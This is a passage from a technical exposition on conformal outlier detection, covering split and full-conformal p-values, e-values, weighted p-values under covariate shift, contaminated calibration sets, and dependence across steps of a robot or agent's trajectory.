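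Liang and colleagues recover the exact guarantee by putting the new image into one of the folds, so that it helps to train the other detectors just as the reference images do, but this requires the engineers to retrain the detectors for every new image.

### Averaging over many splits

A random split also makes the flags depend partly on chance. The engineers could split the data many times and combine the results, but combining p-values introduces the factor of two above. E-values can be averaged without that factor, because if each has an expected value of at most one, so does their average.

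Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, repeat the analysis with several independent splits. In each, they find a threshold $t$ with a version of BH run at a tenth of the final level, and give new image $j$ the value

$$e_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n+1}{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge t\}} & \text{if its score is at least } t,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

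where $n$ is the size of the calibration set. They then average each image's values over the splits.

Suppose there are 999 calibration images and 1,000 new ones, and that four calibration images reach the threshold in every split. In each split, a new image gets an e-value of 1,000/5 = 200 if it reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. An outlier that reaches it in eight of ten splits averages 160, and an ordinary image that reaches it in one averages 20. By the formula in the previous section, flagging $k$ images with e-values of at least $e$ supports a level of $1{,}000/(ke)$. For a level of 10%, 63 images with e-values of 160 are enough, but the technician would need 500 with e-values of 20. The e-BH procedure flags the largest group that meets the chosen level, so it tends to drop images that reach the threshold in only a few splits.

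A single inlier's value can average more than one, but Bashari and colleagues prove that the values of all the inliers in a batch of $m$ images sum to at most $m$ on average, which is all the FDR guarantee requires. They also give better models more weight in the average, provided the weights depend only on the pooled calibration and test scores and not on which score belongs to which set.

Their simulations resemble the example with 100 measurements, except that five of the measurements are raised by 1.8 to 4.6 standard deviations in outliers. They analysed the same data 100 times, with AdaDetect and with an average over ten AdaDetect splits. Averaging made the flags more consistent. It also caught more outliers in some cases with a large shift, but fewer when the shift was small, because different splits then found different outliers. With a single split, e-BH caught fewer outliers than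 AdaDetect, so the method is useful only when it combines repeated splits.

### Removing the split

Lee and colleagues object that averaging favours the outliers that nearly every split detects. Their full-conformal e-values use the same formula as Bashari and colleagues', but they use all the reference images for both training and calibration. In the simplest version, the engineers train a detector only once, on the reference images and the whole batch together, without labels to distinguish the two. BH on the corresponding p-values then flags exactly the same images as e-BH.

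This version can lose power because the training data include the batch's outliers, so Lee and colleagues also allow a separate detector for each new image. The detector for the cat has to treat the cat and the reference images alike, but it can use the other new images in any way, for example as unlabelled examples or to choose among several models.

In this version, applying BH to the p-values no longer guarantees FDR control. The cat's detector can treat the casserole dish differently from the other points, and the dish's detector can do the same with the cat, so the p-values need not be PRDS, the form of positive dependence that BH's guarantee relies on. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the FDR exceeds its limit. E-BH still controls the FDR because its guarantee holds under any dependence.

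A full-conformal e-value still cannot exceed $n+1$, so for a given $n$, e-BH has the same minimum number of flags as BH, but $n$ is now the size of the whole reference set. With 200 reference images, a batch of 100 and a level of 10%, e-BH must flag at least five images if it flags any, compared with ten after an even split. The extra computation can be large. If the engineers also want no image to influence the detector that scores it, they need about 20,000 training runs to fit separate detectors for this small batch.

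| Method | Number of trainings | Limit on the false-alarm rate for one inlier | Proven control of the FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split p-values | One | The chosen level | BH |
| AdaDetect | One per batch | The chosen level | BH |
| Integrative p-values | One per candidate model | The chosen level | Conditional calibration |
| Cross-conformal p-values | One per fold | About twice the level, or more with little data | None for BH |
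| Averaged e-values with AdaDetect | One per split and batch | None for a single inlier | e-BH |
| Full-conformal e-values | From one per batch to many per image | The chosen level | e-BH |

A robot that must decide within a second cannot wait for a batch or retrain its detector, so its options are split, integrative and cross-conformal p-values. With a few hundred ordinary evenings recorded, split p-values are the natural choice, and any labelled intrusions can be used to train the detector or to compute integrative p-values. The nightly review has hours to run, so it can use the other methods, though they may gain little power with so few outliers per batch.

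## Correcting for shifted or contaminated reference data

Suppose the engineers collect their calibration images in the autumn, when one evening in ten has a dinner party that fills the rack with large pots and serving dishes. The detector saw few such images in training, so it gives them higher scores. At the 5% threshold it flags 2% of everyday images and 32% of party images, which averages to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. In December, half of the evenings have parties, so the false-alarm rate rises to 17%, although none of the loads is an outlier.

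The methods described so far assume that ordinary images still come from the same distribution as the reference data, and that the reference data contain only inliers. The second assumption is false if nobody noticed the cat in one of the calibration images. Both assumptions can fail even when all the images are independent.

### Weighted conformal p-values

The engineers can correct for the extra parties by giving each party image more weight. The right weight for an image is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of such images among inliers in December divided by their share during calibration. This is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for party images and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for everyday images. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so the engineers can use 9 and 1.

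Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this kind of weighting for prediction intervals. For outlier detection, with weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ for the calibration images and $w_{n+1}$ for the new one, the weighted conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{w_{n+1} + \sum_{i \le n:\, S_i \ge S_{n+1}} w_i}{w_{n+1} + \sum_{i \le n} w_i}.$$

Suppose the 99 calibration images include 10 from parties, and a new party image comes in. One everyday image and three party images score at least as high as the new one. The ordinary p-value is (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05, so the robot stops. The weighted p-value is (9 + 1 + 27)/(9 + 89 + 90) = 37/188, or about 0.20, so the robot carries on.

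The proof is a weighted version of the ranking argument. Let $f$ be the probability density of the calibration images and $g = wf$ the density of December's inliers. Pool the $n+1$ images and forget which one is new. If the new one is image $i$, the joint density of the pool is

$$g(x_i)\prod_{j \ne i} f(x_j) = w(x_i)\prod_{j} f(x_j).$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so image $i$ is the new one with probability $w_i$ divided by the total weight. The rest follows the earlier argument for tied scores, with shares of the total weight in place of counts. Together, the images that would get a weighted p-value of at most $t$ as the new image hold at most a share $t$ of the total weight, so the new image is one of them with probability at most $t$.

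The factorisation uses independence, whereas the ordinary argument needed only exchangeability.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weighting on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They aimed for intervals that contain 90% of new values, then shifted two of the five input variables in the test data. The ordinary intervals contained only 82.2% of the new values. With the correct weights, the share was 90.8%, but it varied more from one random split to the next. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the same drawback more generally. Weighting preserves the average guarantee, but the distribution of error rates across individual calibration sets has heavier tails. The Beta distribution from the section on calibration sets no longer applies, and error rates far above the target become more common.

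### Which changes count as harmless

Unlike the ordinary test, the weighted test treats an image as an inlier if the image could have come from the calibration conditions in their new proportions. Using it requires specifying which conditions may change.

*Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) gives two versions of this choice. In the first, the weights come from how the calibration set was built. A bank might include extra women in its reference set of normal transactions to balance the sexes, and would then know the weights exactly. In the second, the user names some features $X$ whose distribution may change, and tests only whether the rest of the observation still depends on $X$ as before (a change in $X$ alone is called covariate shift). For the robot, $X$ could be the kind of load and the brightness of the kitchen.

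Reweighting can hide the novelty that the engineers want to detect. If $X$ included "animal on the rack", a cat would be treated as a change of conditions. The risk is greatest when the engineers let an algorithm learn the weights from whole images instead of choosing $X$ themselves. A common method trains a classifier to tell the calibration images from the new ones and converts its output into a likelihood ratio. AdaDetect, described in the previous section, uses almost the same classifier to produce its novelty score. An image that looks typical of the new batch gets a high novelty score in AdaDetect, but here it gets a large weight, which raises its p-value. If the cat gets a weight of 20 and the 99 calibration images have an average weight of 1, the cat's p-value is at least 20/119, or 0.17, whatever its score.

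The engineers have to decide which changes are harmless, such as more pots, and which are not, such as more cats, because no statistical method can determine this. They should preferably decide before they see the new images, and they have to estimate the weights from the harmless features only.

### Unknown weights and missing overlap

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that correct coverage requires the covariate-shift assumption to hold and the likelihood ratio to be known or well approximated. With two kinds of load, the effect of an error is easy to calculate. If 60% of December's evenings turn out to be parties, the party weight should have been 13.5 instead of 9, so the relative weights were off by a factor of 1.5. In general, if the relative weight of any two images is off by a factor of at most $r$, the false-alarm rate at level $\alpha$ is at most

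$$\frac{r\alpha}{1 + (r-1)\alpha},$$

because the error can multiply the odds of a high score by no more than $r$. For $r = 1.5$ and a level of 5%, the limit is 7.3%. For $r = 4$ it is 17.4%, slightly worse than the 17% with no correction at all. The formula assumes that the engineers estimated the weights from separate data. With images in place of two categories, the classifier has far more ways to be wrong.

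The conditions must also overlap, meaning that anything that can happen in December must have had some chance of happening during calibration. If the family has bought a wok and no calibration image could have shown one, the likelihood ratio is infinite and the p-value is 1. The robot will then never stop for a wok, or for anything else the engineers declared harmless but never recorded. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, clip the largest and smallest 5% of the estimated weights. This makes alarms possible again, but the exact guarantee is lost because the clipped weights are no longer the likelihood ratio.

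### How large weights use up calibration data

Even correct weights are costly. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted images that would be as informative as the weighted ones is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 89 images with a weight of 1 and 10 with a weight of 9, this gives 179²/899, or about 36. If every December evening were a party, the everyday images would have a weight of zero, leaving the robot only 10 images for comparison.

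The smallest possible p-value now depends on the new image's own weight. It is 1/180, or 0.006, for an everyday image, and 9/188, or 0.048, for a party image. The robot can therefore stop for a party image at a level of 5% only if the image scores above all 99 calibration images, and at a level of 1% it can never stop for one. In the nightly review, with a batch of 1,000 images and an FDR limit of 10%, BH can flag a party image only if it flags at least 479 images in total, compared with 100 under equal weights.

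Smoothing removes this floor but adds more noise than before. A party image that scores above every calibration image gets a p-value drawn at random between 0 and 0.048.

Hennhöfer and Preisach measured the loss on nine standard data sets. On one set of breast-tumour measurements, with 178 reference observations and 92 test observations, the unweighted method caught 28% of the outliers and the weighted method caught none. With smoothing, they caught 44% and 9%, respectively. Hennhöfer and Preisach had split the data at random, so the inliers had not shifted and the classifier could detect only chance differences and the outliers themselves. The results therefore illustrate what happens when someone corrects for a shift that isn't there. They propose reading p-values off a smooth curve fitted to the weighted scores. This caught 35% of the outliers on the same data, but like the unweighted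 version described earlier, it has no guarantee at any finite sample size.

### Weighted p-values in a batch

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure works with ordinary conformal p-values because they are positively dependent. A calibration set with lower scores lowers every inlier's p-value or leaves it unchanged. When the p-values are weighted, the same change in calibration scores can lower one p-value and raise another.

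Suppose all the party images in the calibration set score higher than all the everyday ones. A new everyday image scores between the two groups, and a new party image scores above everything. Their p-values depend on how many parties the calibration set happens to contain:

| Party images among 99 | Everyday image, between the groups | Party image, above everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.048 |
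| 6 | 0.37 | 0.058 |

With fewer party images, less weight lies above the everyday image's score, so its p-value falls. But the total weight also shrinks, so the party image's own weight is a larger share of it, and the party image's p-value rises. Jin and Candès prove that positive dependence can fail in this way, and find that it is likely to fail when the heavily weighted observations also look the most unusual. This can arise naturally because rare conditions tend to have both high scores and large weights.

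They therefore propose a different procedure, weighted conformalized selection. For each image $j$ in a batch of $m$:

1. Add image $j$ to the calibration set. For every other image in the batch, compute the share of this enlarged set's weight that scores higher.
2. Run BH on these shares, with a p-value of zero for image $j$, and let $R_j$ be the number of images flagged.
3. Make image $j$ a candidate if its own weighted p-value is at most $\alpha R_j/m$.

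The enlarged set doesn't record which of its members is image $j$, so $R_j$ carries no information about that either. The weighted ranking argument therefore still holds with $R_j$ fixed, and each inlier is tested fairly against its own cutoff.

The cutoff for image $j$ is computed as if $R_j$ images were flagged in total, but there may be fewer candidates than that. The last step is therefore to find the largest $r$ for which at least $r$ candidates have $R_j \le r$, and to flag only those candidates. This can discard many candidates, so Jin and Candès recommend first multiplying every $R_j$ by a random number between 0 and 1, which keeps more flags. With either kind of pruning, the FDR is at most $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is again the share of inliers in the batch, provided that the weights are correct and all the observations are independent. If the weights were estimated from separate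 data and are off by the factor of 1.5 from the earlier example, the bound for a large batch rises from 10% to about 15%.

Plain BH also stayed within its limit in their experiments. They tried both procedures on a bank's records of 41,188 marketing calls, treating the successful calls as outliers and selecting test customers who were older and more often married than the calibration customers. The two procedures' decisions differed in at most five of about 3,700 cases. Whether BH was safe in general was unresolved for three years.

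*Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) proves that BH with weighted conformal p-values can exceed its target FDR. In Lim's example, with 80 calibration points, 8 tests and a target of 10%, the FDR is 11.4%, or 1.136 times the target. The case is extreme, since the largest weight is 137 times the smallest. It is also a selection problem, in which the aim is to find candidates whose unseen outcomes are good enough. Several good candidates share one p-value close to a BH cutoff, so chance variation in the calibration data decides whether BH selects them. BH tends to select them in the same draws in which the false candidates' p-values are too small, so the errors don't average out.

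For $n$ calibration points, $m$ tests, a level of $\alpha$ and a largest weight $B$ times the smallest, Lim shows that the worst relative excess over the target is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{Bm}{n\alpha}}$$

when this quantity is small. The upper bound holds at every sample size with $B \le n$, while the matching lower bound comes from an idealised large-sample model. Outlier detection seems to be a milder case. If the batch contains no outliers, the excess is only of order $B/n$ for a fixed number of tests.

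Lim proposes running BH at a lower level $\alpha'$, chosen so that $\alpha'$ plus the largest possible excess is at most $\alpha$. The proved version is very conservative. For 100 tests at a level of 10% and a weight ratio of 9, the engineers would need about 340,000 calibration images to be sure that unadjusted BH keeps the FDR below 13%. An unproved rule of thumb puts the relative excess at no more than $0.17\sqrt{Bm/(n\alpha)}$ when $B$ is at most a tenth of $n$, and it covers every bad case that Lim's computer searches found. Under this rule, engineers with 10,000 calibration images would run BH at 8.5% instead of 10%.

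For the nightly review, Jin and Candès's procedure is the better choice because it needs no retraining and its guarantee is exact if the weights are exact. Lee and colleagues also extend their full-conformal e-values to a known shift. If the technician only wants to know whether a batch contains any outlier, *CONFHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) provides a weighted p-value for the whole batch. It compares the batch with random reshuffles of the batch and calibration data, and weights each reshuffle by the product of the weights of the images that land in the batch. The spread of these products grows quickly with batch size, so with ten images and a weight ratio of 9, one reshuffle can count 3.5 billion times as much as another.

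### Hidden outliers in the calibration set

Now suppose the conditions haven't changed, but some of the calibration images aren't ordinary. Three of the 99 images scored at least as high as the cat, which gave the cat a p-value of 0.04. If two of those three show the same cat on earlier evenings, removing them lowers the p-value to 2/98, or about 0.02. Outliers hidden in the calibration data usually score high, so they make new outliers look less unusual.

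They make false alarms rarer too. At a level of 5%, the robot stops for an image that ranks among the top five of the 100 pooled scores. If three hidden outliers always take the top three places, an ordinary image has to rank first or second among the 97 inliers, and the false-alarm rate is 2.1%. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the general bound. With $n_0$ inliers and $n_1$ hidden outliers in the calibration set,

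$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(h - \alpha\big),$$

where $h$ is the average share of the hidden outliers that score above the alarm threshold. The test is conservative whenever $h$ is greater than $\alpha$, which for a 5% test means that more than one hidden outlier in 20 scores above the threshold. Even a mediocre detector should manage that.

Contamination mainly threatens power, but the bound also fails to protect the level when the detector gives outliers lower scores than inliers, or when someone has planted outliers designed to look normal. Even then, the false-alarm rate rises only slightly. An ordinary image that ranks in the top five of all 100 scores must also rank in the top five of the 97 inliers, so its chance of causing an alarm is at most 5/97, or 5.2%. With 20 hidden outliers among the 99 images, the limit would be 5/80, or 6.3%.

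Deleting the highest calibration scores without looking at the images can raise the false-alarm rate. If all 99 images were ordinary, deleting the top three would raise it from 5% to 7%, because the most unusual inliers would be missing from the comparison.

Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the highest-scoring calibration images and remove only the confirmed outliers. They prove that the false-alarm rate then exceeds the level by at most about $1/(n_0+1)$, as long as the remaining outliers still tend to score high. The proof holds when the person checks up to $\alpha(n+1)$ images. At a level of 5%, that is five of the 99 kitchen images, which takes a few minutes.

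They tested this on photographs of everyday objects and animals, with outliers from six other image collections and a level of 1%. These are the averages:

| Cleaning method | False-alarm rate, 1% contamination | Same, 3% | Same, 5% | Outliers caught at 5% contamination, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the highest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
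| Check the 50 highest, delete confirmed outliers | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Delete every outlier (needs complete labels) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting scores without checking them catches the most outliers, but only because it exceeds the 1% false-alarm limit. Checking 50 images recovers most of the power lost to contamination. Using the same 50 checks to build a small clean calibration set from a random sample doesn't help, because 50 images are too few to produce a p-value as low as 0.01.

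More contamination makes the checks less effective, partly because Bashari and colleagues also contaminated the training data at the same rate. A detector trained on data that includes cat images is worse at ranking cats near the top, so the person checking sees fewer of them.

Weighting makes a hidden outlier more harmful. In the December example, a party image with an unnoticed cat counts nine times. A new party image that scores above every calibration image except that one gets a p-value of 18/188, or 0.096. That one image can therefore stop the robot from raising an alarm at the 5% level for any party image that scores below it. The engineers should check the high-scoring images with the largest weights first.

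## Why the steps of one trajectory are not exchangeable

The robot's 99 calibration images came from 99 different evenings, so they were slow to collect. Its camera takes an image every second, so one evening supplies hundreds, and the engineers will be tempted to use them all. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* to detect changes in an agent's environment. They run the agent, score each move from one state to the next, and put the scores of consecutive moves into one calibration set.

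Nothing in the p-value formula prevents this, but the steps of a run are not exchangeable, for four separate reasons.

### Four causes

Neighbouring steps resemble each other. A greasy pan in view now will probably still be in view a second later, so high scores usually come in runs, as in the sticky sequence of coin tosses from the first section. Scoring each image by comparing it with the previous ones can add further dependence. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, point out that such scores may be strongly dependent over time even when the underlying data are exchangeable.

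Early and late steps differ systematically. Suppose a full rack looks less like the training images than an empty one, so the last five of a run's 100 steps always score higher than the first 95. A 5% test calibrated on pooled steps then flags almost all of the last five steps and none of the others. The average false-alarm rate is about 5%, as intended, but almost every ordinary run ends with an alarm. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found a related pattern in runs of up to 50 steps by agents built on four language models. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

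Each run also has its own task and conditions. The kitchen, the lamp and the dishes stay the same throughout a run, so even steps that are far apart are related.

Fourth, the agent's actions change what it sees next. If the robot sets a glass down crookedly, the glass is crooked in every later image. Lin and colleagues note that each step of a language-model agent builds on its own earlier outputs, and their measurements confirm that errors at different steps of a run are correlated. Requests for help also change later images. If the engineers recorded the calibration runs without a monitor and the robot now stops for a false alarm, a person reaches in to check, and the next images show a person's arm, which appears in no calibration run. The first false alarm could easily cause a second. Calibration runs recorded with an older monitor instead lack the images that would have followed their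 highest scores, because that monitor stopped the runs there.

### Ten runs counted as a thousand observations

Conditions shared by all the steps of a run can be enough to push the false-alarm rate well above its intended level. Suppose the engineers record ten ordinary runs of 100 steps each and pool all 1,000 scores. In the extreme case, every step in a run has the same score and no two runs tie. Suppose also that the new run is an inlier and that the 11 runs are exchangeable.

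With probability 1/11, the new run outranks all ten calibration runs. Each of its steps then gets the smallest possible p-value,

$$p = \frac{1}{1{,}000 + 1} \approx 0.000999.$$

A test at the 0.1% level therefore flags an ordinary step 9.1% of the time, 91 times the nominal rate. If one calibration run outranks the new one, the p-value rises to 101/1,001, just over 0.10, so the false-alarm rate is 9.1% at every level from 0.1% to 10%.

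These false alarms come in blocks. On average, one in 11 ordinary runs sets off an alarm at all 100 steps, and the other ten set off none. The engineers could easily miss the problem in testing. If they try the detector on five ordinary runs, they have a 10/15 chance of seeing no false alarms, because none occur when the highest-scoring of the 15 runs (ten calibration and five test) is a calibration run.

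Recording more images per run widens the gap between the smallest possible p-value and the probability that an ordinary run gets it. With ten images a second, each run has 1,000 steps and the smallest p-value falls to 1/10,001, but the probability is still 1/11.

Real scores vary within a run, which usually reduces the excess. The excess can't be larger than in this example, at least for a test at 0.1%, because a step outranks all the calibration steps only if its run contains the highest score of all 11 runs. Without ties, the probability of that is 1/11.

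The simplest fix is to use one step per run, such as step 40 of each calibration run and step 40 of the new one. The 11 scores are then exchangeable, and the ordinary guarantee applies. Comparing the same step across runs also removes the difference between early and late steps. But the smallest possible p-value is now 1/11, or 0.091, so the robot can't raise an alarm at the 5% level until the engineers have recorded at least 19 calibration runs. The guarantee also covers only that one step, and a robot that tests all 100 steps has 100 chances to raise a false alarm.

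The runs must still be exchangeable. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitor two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. They calibrate on one summary score per run because the steps within a run are correlated. They warn that a changed environment, a different operator, worn hardware or a drifting sensor would invalidate the guarantee.

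### Giving every run the same weight

Keeping one step in 100 discards most of the recording, and the p-value depends on which step the engineers keep. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use every step but give each run the same total weight. They had in mind problems such as using pupils' test scores from several classrooms to predict the score of a pupil in a new classroom.

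For $K$ calibration runs, let $r_k$ be the share of steps in run $k$ that score at least as high as the new step. Their method corresponds to the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + r_1 + \cdots + r_K}{K+1}.$$

With 99 runs and an average share of 3%, this gives (1 + 2.97)/100, or about 0.04. Weighting runs equally matters most when they differ in length. If nine runs have 100 steps each and a tenth has 1,000, the longest run supplies more than half of the calibration scores when all steps are pooled.

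If the scores of different runs never tie, the false-alarm rate at level $\alpha$ with $K$ runs lies between $\alpha - 2/(K+1)$ and $\alpha$. For 99 runs and a level of 5%, that is between 3% and 5%. The smallest possible p-value is still $1/(K+1)$, so ten runs cannot give a p-value below 1/11, however long the runs are.

The proof assumes that the runs are exchangeable with each other and that the steps within each run are too. An agent's runs can plausibly meet the first condition if its tasks and kitchens come from the same mix as before. The steps will almost never meet the second, because the rack fills up during a run. The engineers can get around this by picking the step to test at random, which makes the order within a run irrelevant. The guarantee then covers a random step of the new run, but the false-alarm rate at the last five steps can be much higher.

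A robot partway through a run can also use the earlier steps of that run. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses this kind of problem, where some observations from the new group are already available and the goal is a marginal guarantee for another observation from that group.

### A bound for any kind of dependence

Another approach is to accept that the data are not exchangeable and bound how much this can weaken the false-alarm guarantee. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani do this in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. Their bound applies to a version of the weighted p-value from the previous section in which the new score has weight 1 and the user must choose a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration score without looking at the data.

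Let $S$ be the list of all $n+1$ scores in order, and $S^i$ the same list with the new score and calibration score $i$ swapped. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same result. In terms of false alarms, the bound is

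$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{TV}(S, S^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

The proof extends the ranking argument by picking one of the $n+1$ scores at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and swapping it with the new score. After this swap, the probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha$, because the scores high enough to cause an alarm have at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight. Undoing the swap of score $i$ changes the probability of an alarm by at most $d_{TV}(S, S^i)$. For exchangeable data, all these distances are zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary guarantee.

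The bound is useful for slow drift. Suppose the engineers keep one image per evening, the evenings are independent, and the distribution of images moves by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation each evening as the lens gets dirty. If each evening counts $\rho$ times as much as the one after it, the excess is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.99$, that is 2 percentage points. But then no p-value can be below $1-\rho$, or 1%. Raising $\rho$ to 0.999 could lower this minimum to 0.1%, but the bound on the excess would rise to 20 points.

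In an experiment on electricity transfers between two Australian states, the target was for 10% of the true values to fall outside their prediction intervals. With equal weights on the data points, 14.8% fell outside, and with weights that decayed by 1% per time point, 11.0% did. After the data were randomly shuffled, equal weights gave 10.1%, so the order of the data had caused the excess.

The engineers can use the bound without knowing the exact distances, but they need some reason to believe that the heavily weighted ones are small. Within a run, they usually have no such reason. In the pooled example, swapping the new score into a calibration run produces a run with 99 equal scores and one different score, which cannot occur in the original data. Every distance is therefore 1, and the bound on the false-alarm rate is 100%. This bound is correct but uninformative, and the actual rate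 was 9.1%.

### Dependence that fades with time

Better bounds are available if the dependence between the robot's scores fades as the time between them grows. Let $\beta(\tau)$ be the total variation distance between the joint distribution of two stretches of the record separated by $\tau$ steps and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The process is β-mixing if $\beta(\tau)$ goes to zero as $\tau$ grows. It is stationary if any stretch has the same distribution wherever it starts.

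Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, prove that for stationary β-mixing data the ordinary split method keeps its guarantee up to a penalty. For a detector trained on separate data, and apart from logarithmic factors, the penalty is of the order of the smallest value of $\sqrt{\tau/n} + 2\beta(\tau)$ over all gaps $\tau$. Barber and Pananjady improve this. For a detector that scores each image on its own, they show that

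$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha + \min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + 2\beta(\tau)\right\}.$$

Suppose a faulty kitchen lamp is either bright or dim and stays as it is with probability 0.9 at each step. If the scores depend on nothing else that persists, $2\beta(\tau)$ is at most $0.8^{\tau+1}$. These are the largest possible excesses:

| Consecutive calibration steps | Best gap | Limit on the excess |
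|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 17 points |
| 1,000 | 23 | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 34 | 0.4 points |

With 1,000 steps, the earlier formula allows a loss of about 15 percentage points, even without its constants and logarithms. The new bound is close to the best possible of its kind, since Barber and Pananjady construct stationary sequences whose loss is nearly a quarter of the bound. But it adds to the test's level instead of multiplying it. With 1,000 steps, a 5% test has a false-alarm rate of at most 7.8%, which many users could accept, but the limit for a 0.1% test is 2.9%.

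The engineers have to know that the process is stationary and how fast its dependence fades, and they can't learn either from a short recording. The lamp is a fair model for a camera that watches the same kitchen for months. It is a poor model for a run of loading the dishwasher, which isn't stationary because the rack starts empty and ends full. The evening's task also stays the same until the end of the run, so part of the dependence never fades. If dependence disappeared only after 100 steps, the limit for 1,000 calibration steps would be about 10 points, close to the 9 points lost in the pooled example.

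Block methods compare whole stretches of the record with each other, keeping the order within each stretch. Victor Chernozhukov and others proposed one in 2018, which Oliveira and colleagues discuss. For data that are not exchangeable, its guarantee requires that dependence fade over time and that the score approach the ideal one as the training data grow. A neural network trained on a few hundred demonstrations may never meet the second requirement. Block length is also hard to choose for an agent. Blocks of ten steps would give the engineers 100 calibration blocks from their ten runs, but blocks from the same run still share a kitchen and a task. Blocks as long as the runs avoid this problem, but there are only ten of them, so the smallest possible p-value is again 1/11.

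### Weights and levels that adapt

If nobody knows how the scores depend on the past, a detector can try to learn this while running. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha et al., 2026) uses the size of a general-purpose forecasting model's error as the novelty score. It computes weighted p-values from past errors, and after every ten observations it adjusts the weights so that the recent p-values are spread more evenly between 0 and 1. Each observation gets 15 p-values, from forecasts made 1 to 15 steps ahead, and the detector uses their median.

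They tested this on seven public collections of time series with three forecasting models. These are the average false-alarm rates per observation:

| Forecasting model | Adaptive weights | Fixed calibration set | Bell curve fitted to the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 7.7% | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| TiRex | 8.4% | 10.7% | 11.9% |

Adaptive weights did best with every model. But Martinez Gil and colleagues chose each threshold afterwards, using the true labels to get the best detection results. The table therefore doesn't show what happens when a user sets a level of 5% in advance. Their calibration error is more relevant here, and it averaged 2.5 to 2.9 points with adaptive weights and 3.8 to 4.4 points with a fixed calibration set. In simulations where the signal drifted or jumped, adaptive weights also gave p-values closer to the true ones than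 a fixed calibration set or equal weights on the latest 2,000 scores did.

Martinez Gil and colleagues cite the bound from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* for their guarantee. That bound requires weights fixed in advance, but their weights depend on earlier scores. A version for such weights exists, but it uses distances between conditional distributions given the weights, and nobody can calculate those distances for a real signal. The measured rates are therefore good evidence that the method works on similar signals, but they are not a finite-sample guarantee.

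Adaptation can also make the detector stop flagging an anomaly that persists. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method flags the start of an unusual stretch and then quickly adjusts to it. They count this as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. That makes sense for an engineer who has already seen the first alarm, but if the robot missed that alarm and the cat stayed on the rack, the detector would gradually start to score the later images as normal.

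Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the level instead of the weights in 2021. Applied to alarms, their rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - A_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the level used at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ is a small step size, and $A_t$ is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 otherwise. Each alarm lowers the level, and each quiet step raises it a little. The level can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the detector raises no alarms and above 1 it always does. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps shows that the share of steps with an alarm differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, that is 10 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1 point after 10,000.

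The adaptive method's guarantee holds for any sequence of scores, including those of an agent that changes its own surroundings, but it covers only the long-run average alarm rate. A robot that ignored its camera and raised an alarm at every twentieth step would also have an alarm rate of 5%. Oliveira and colleagues note that the adaptive method gives no marginal guarantee, meaning no limit on the probability of a false alarm at any particular step. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) uses an adaptive level to detect tampering with pedestrian counters in Melbourne. The seasons change the normal counts there, so the paper describes the usual finite-sample bound as only an "idealised target".

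The rule also counts both true and false alarms unless someone tells the robot which ones were false. During a week of ordinary evenings, it keeps raising the level until about 5% of the steps cause an alarm. If the cat is then always in the dishwasher, the rule lowers the level until the robot ignores the cat 95% of the time.

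## Calibrating on whole trajectories

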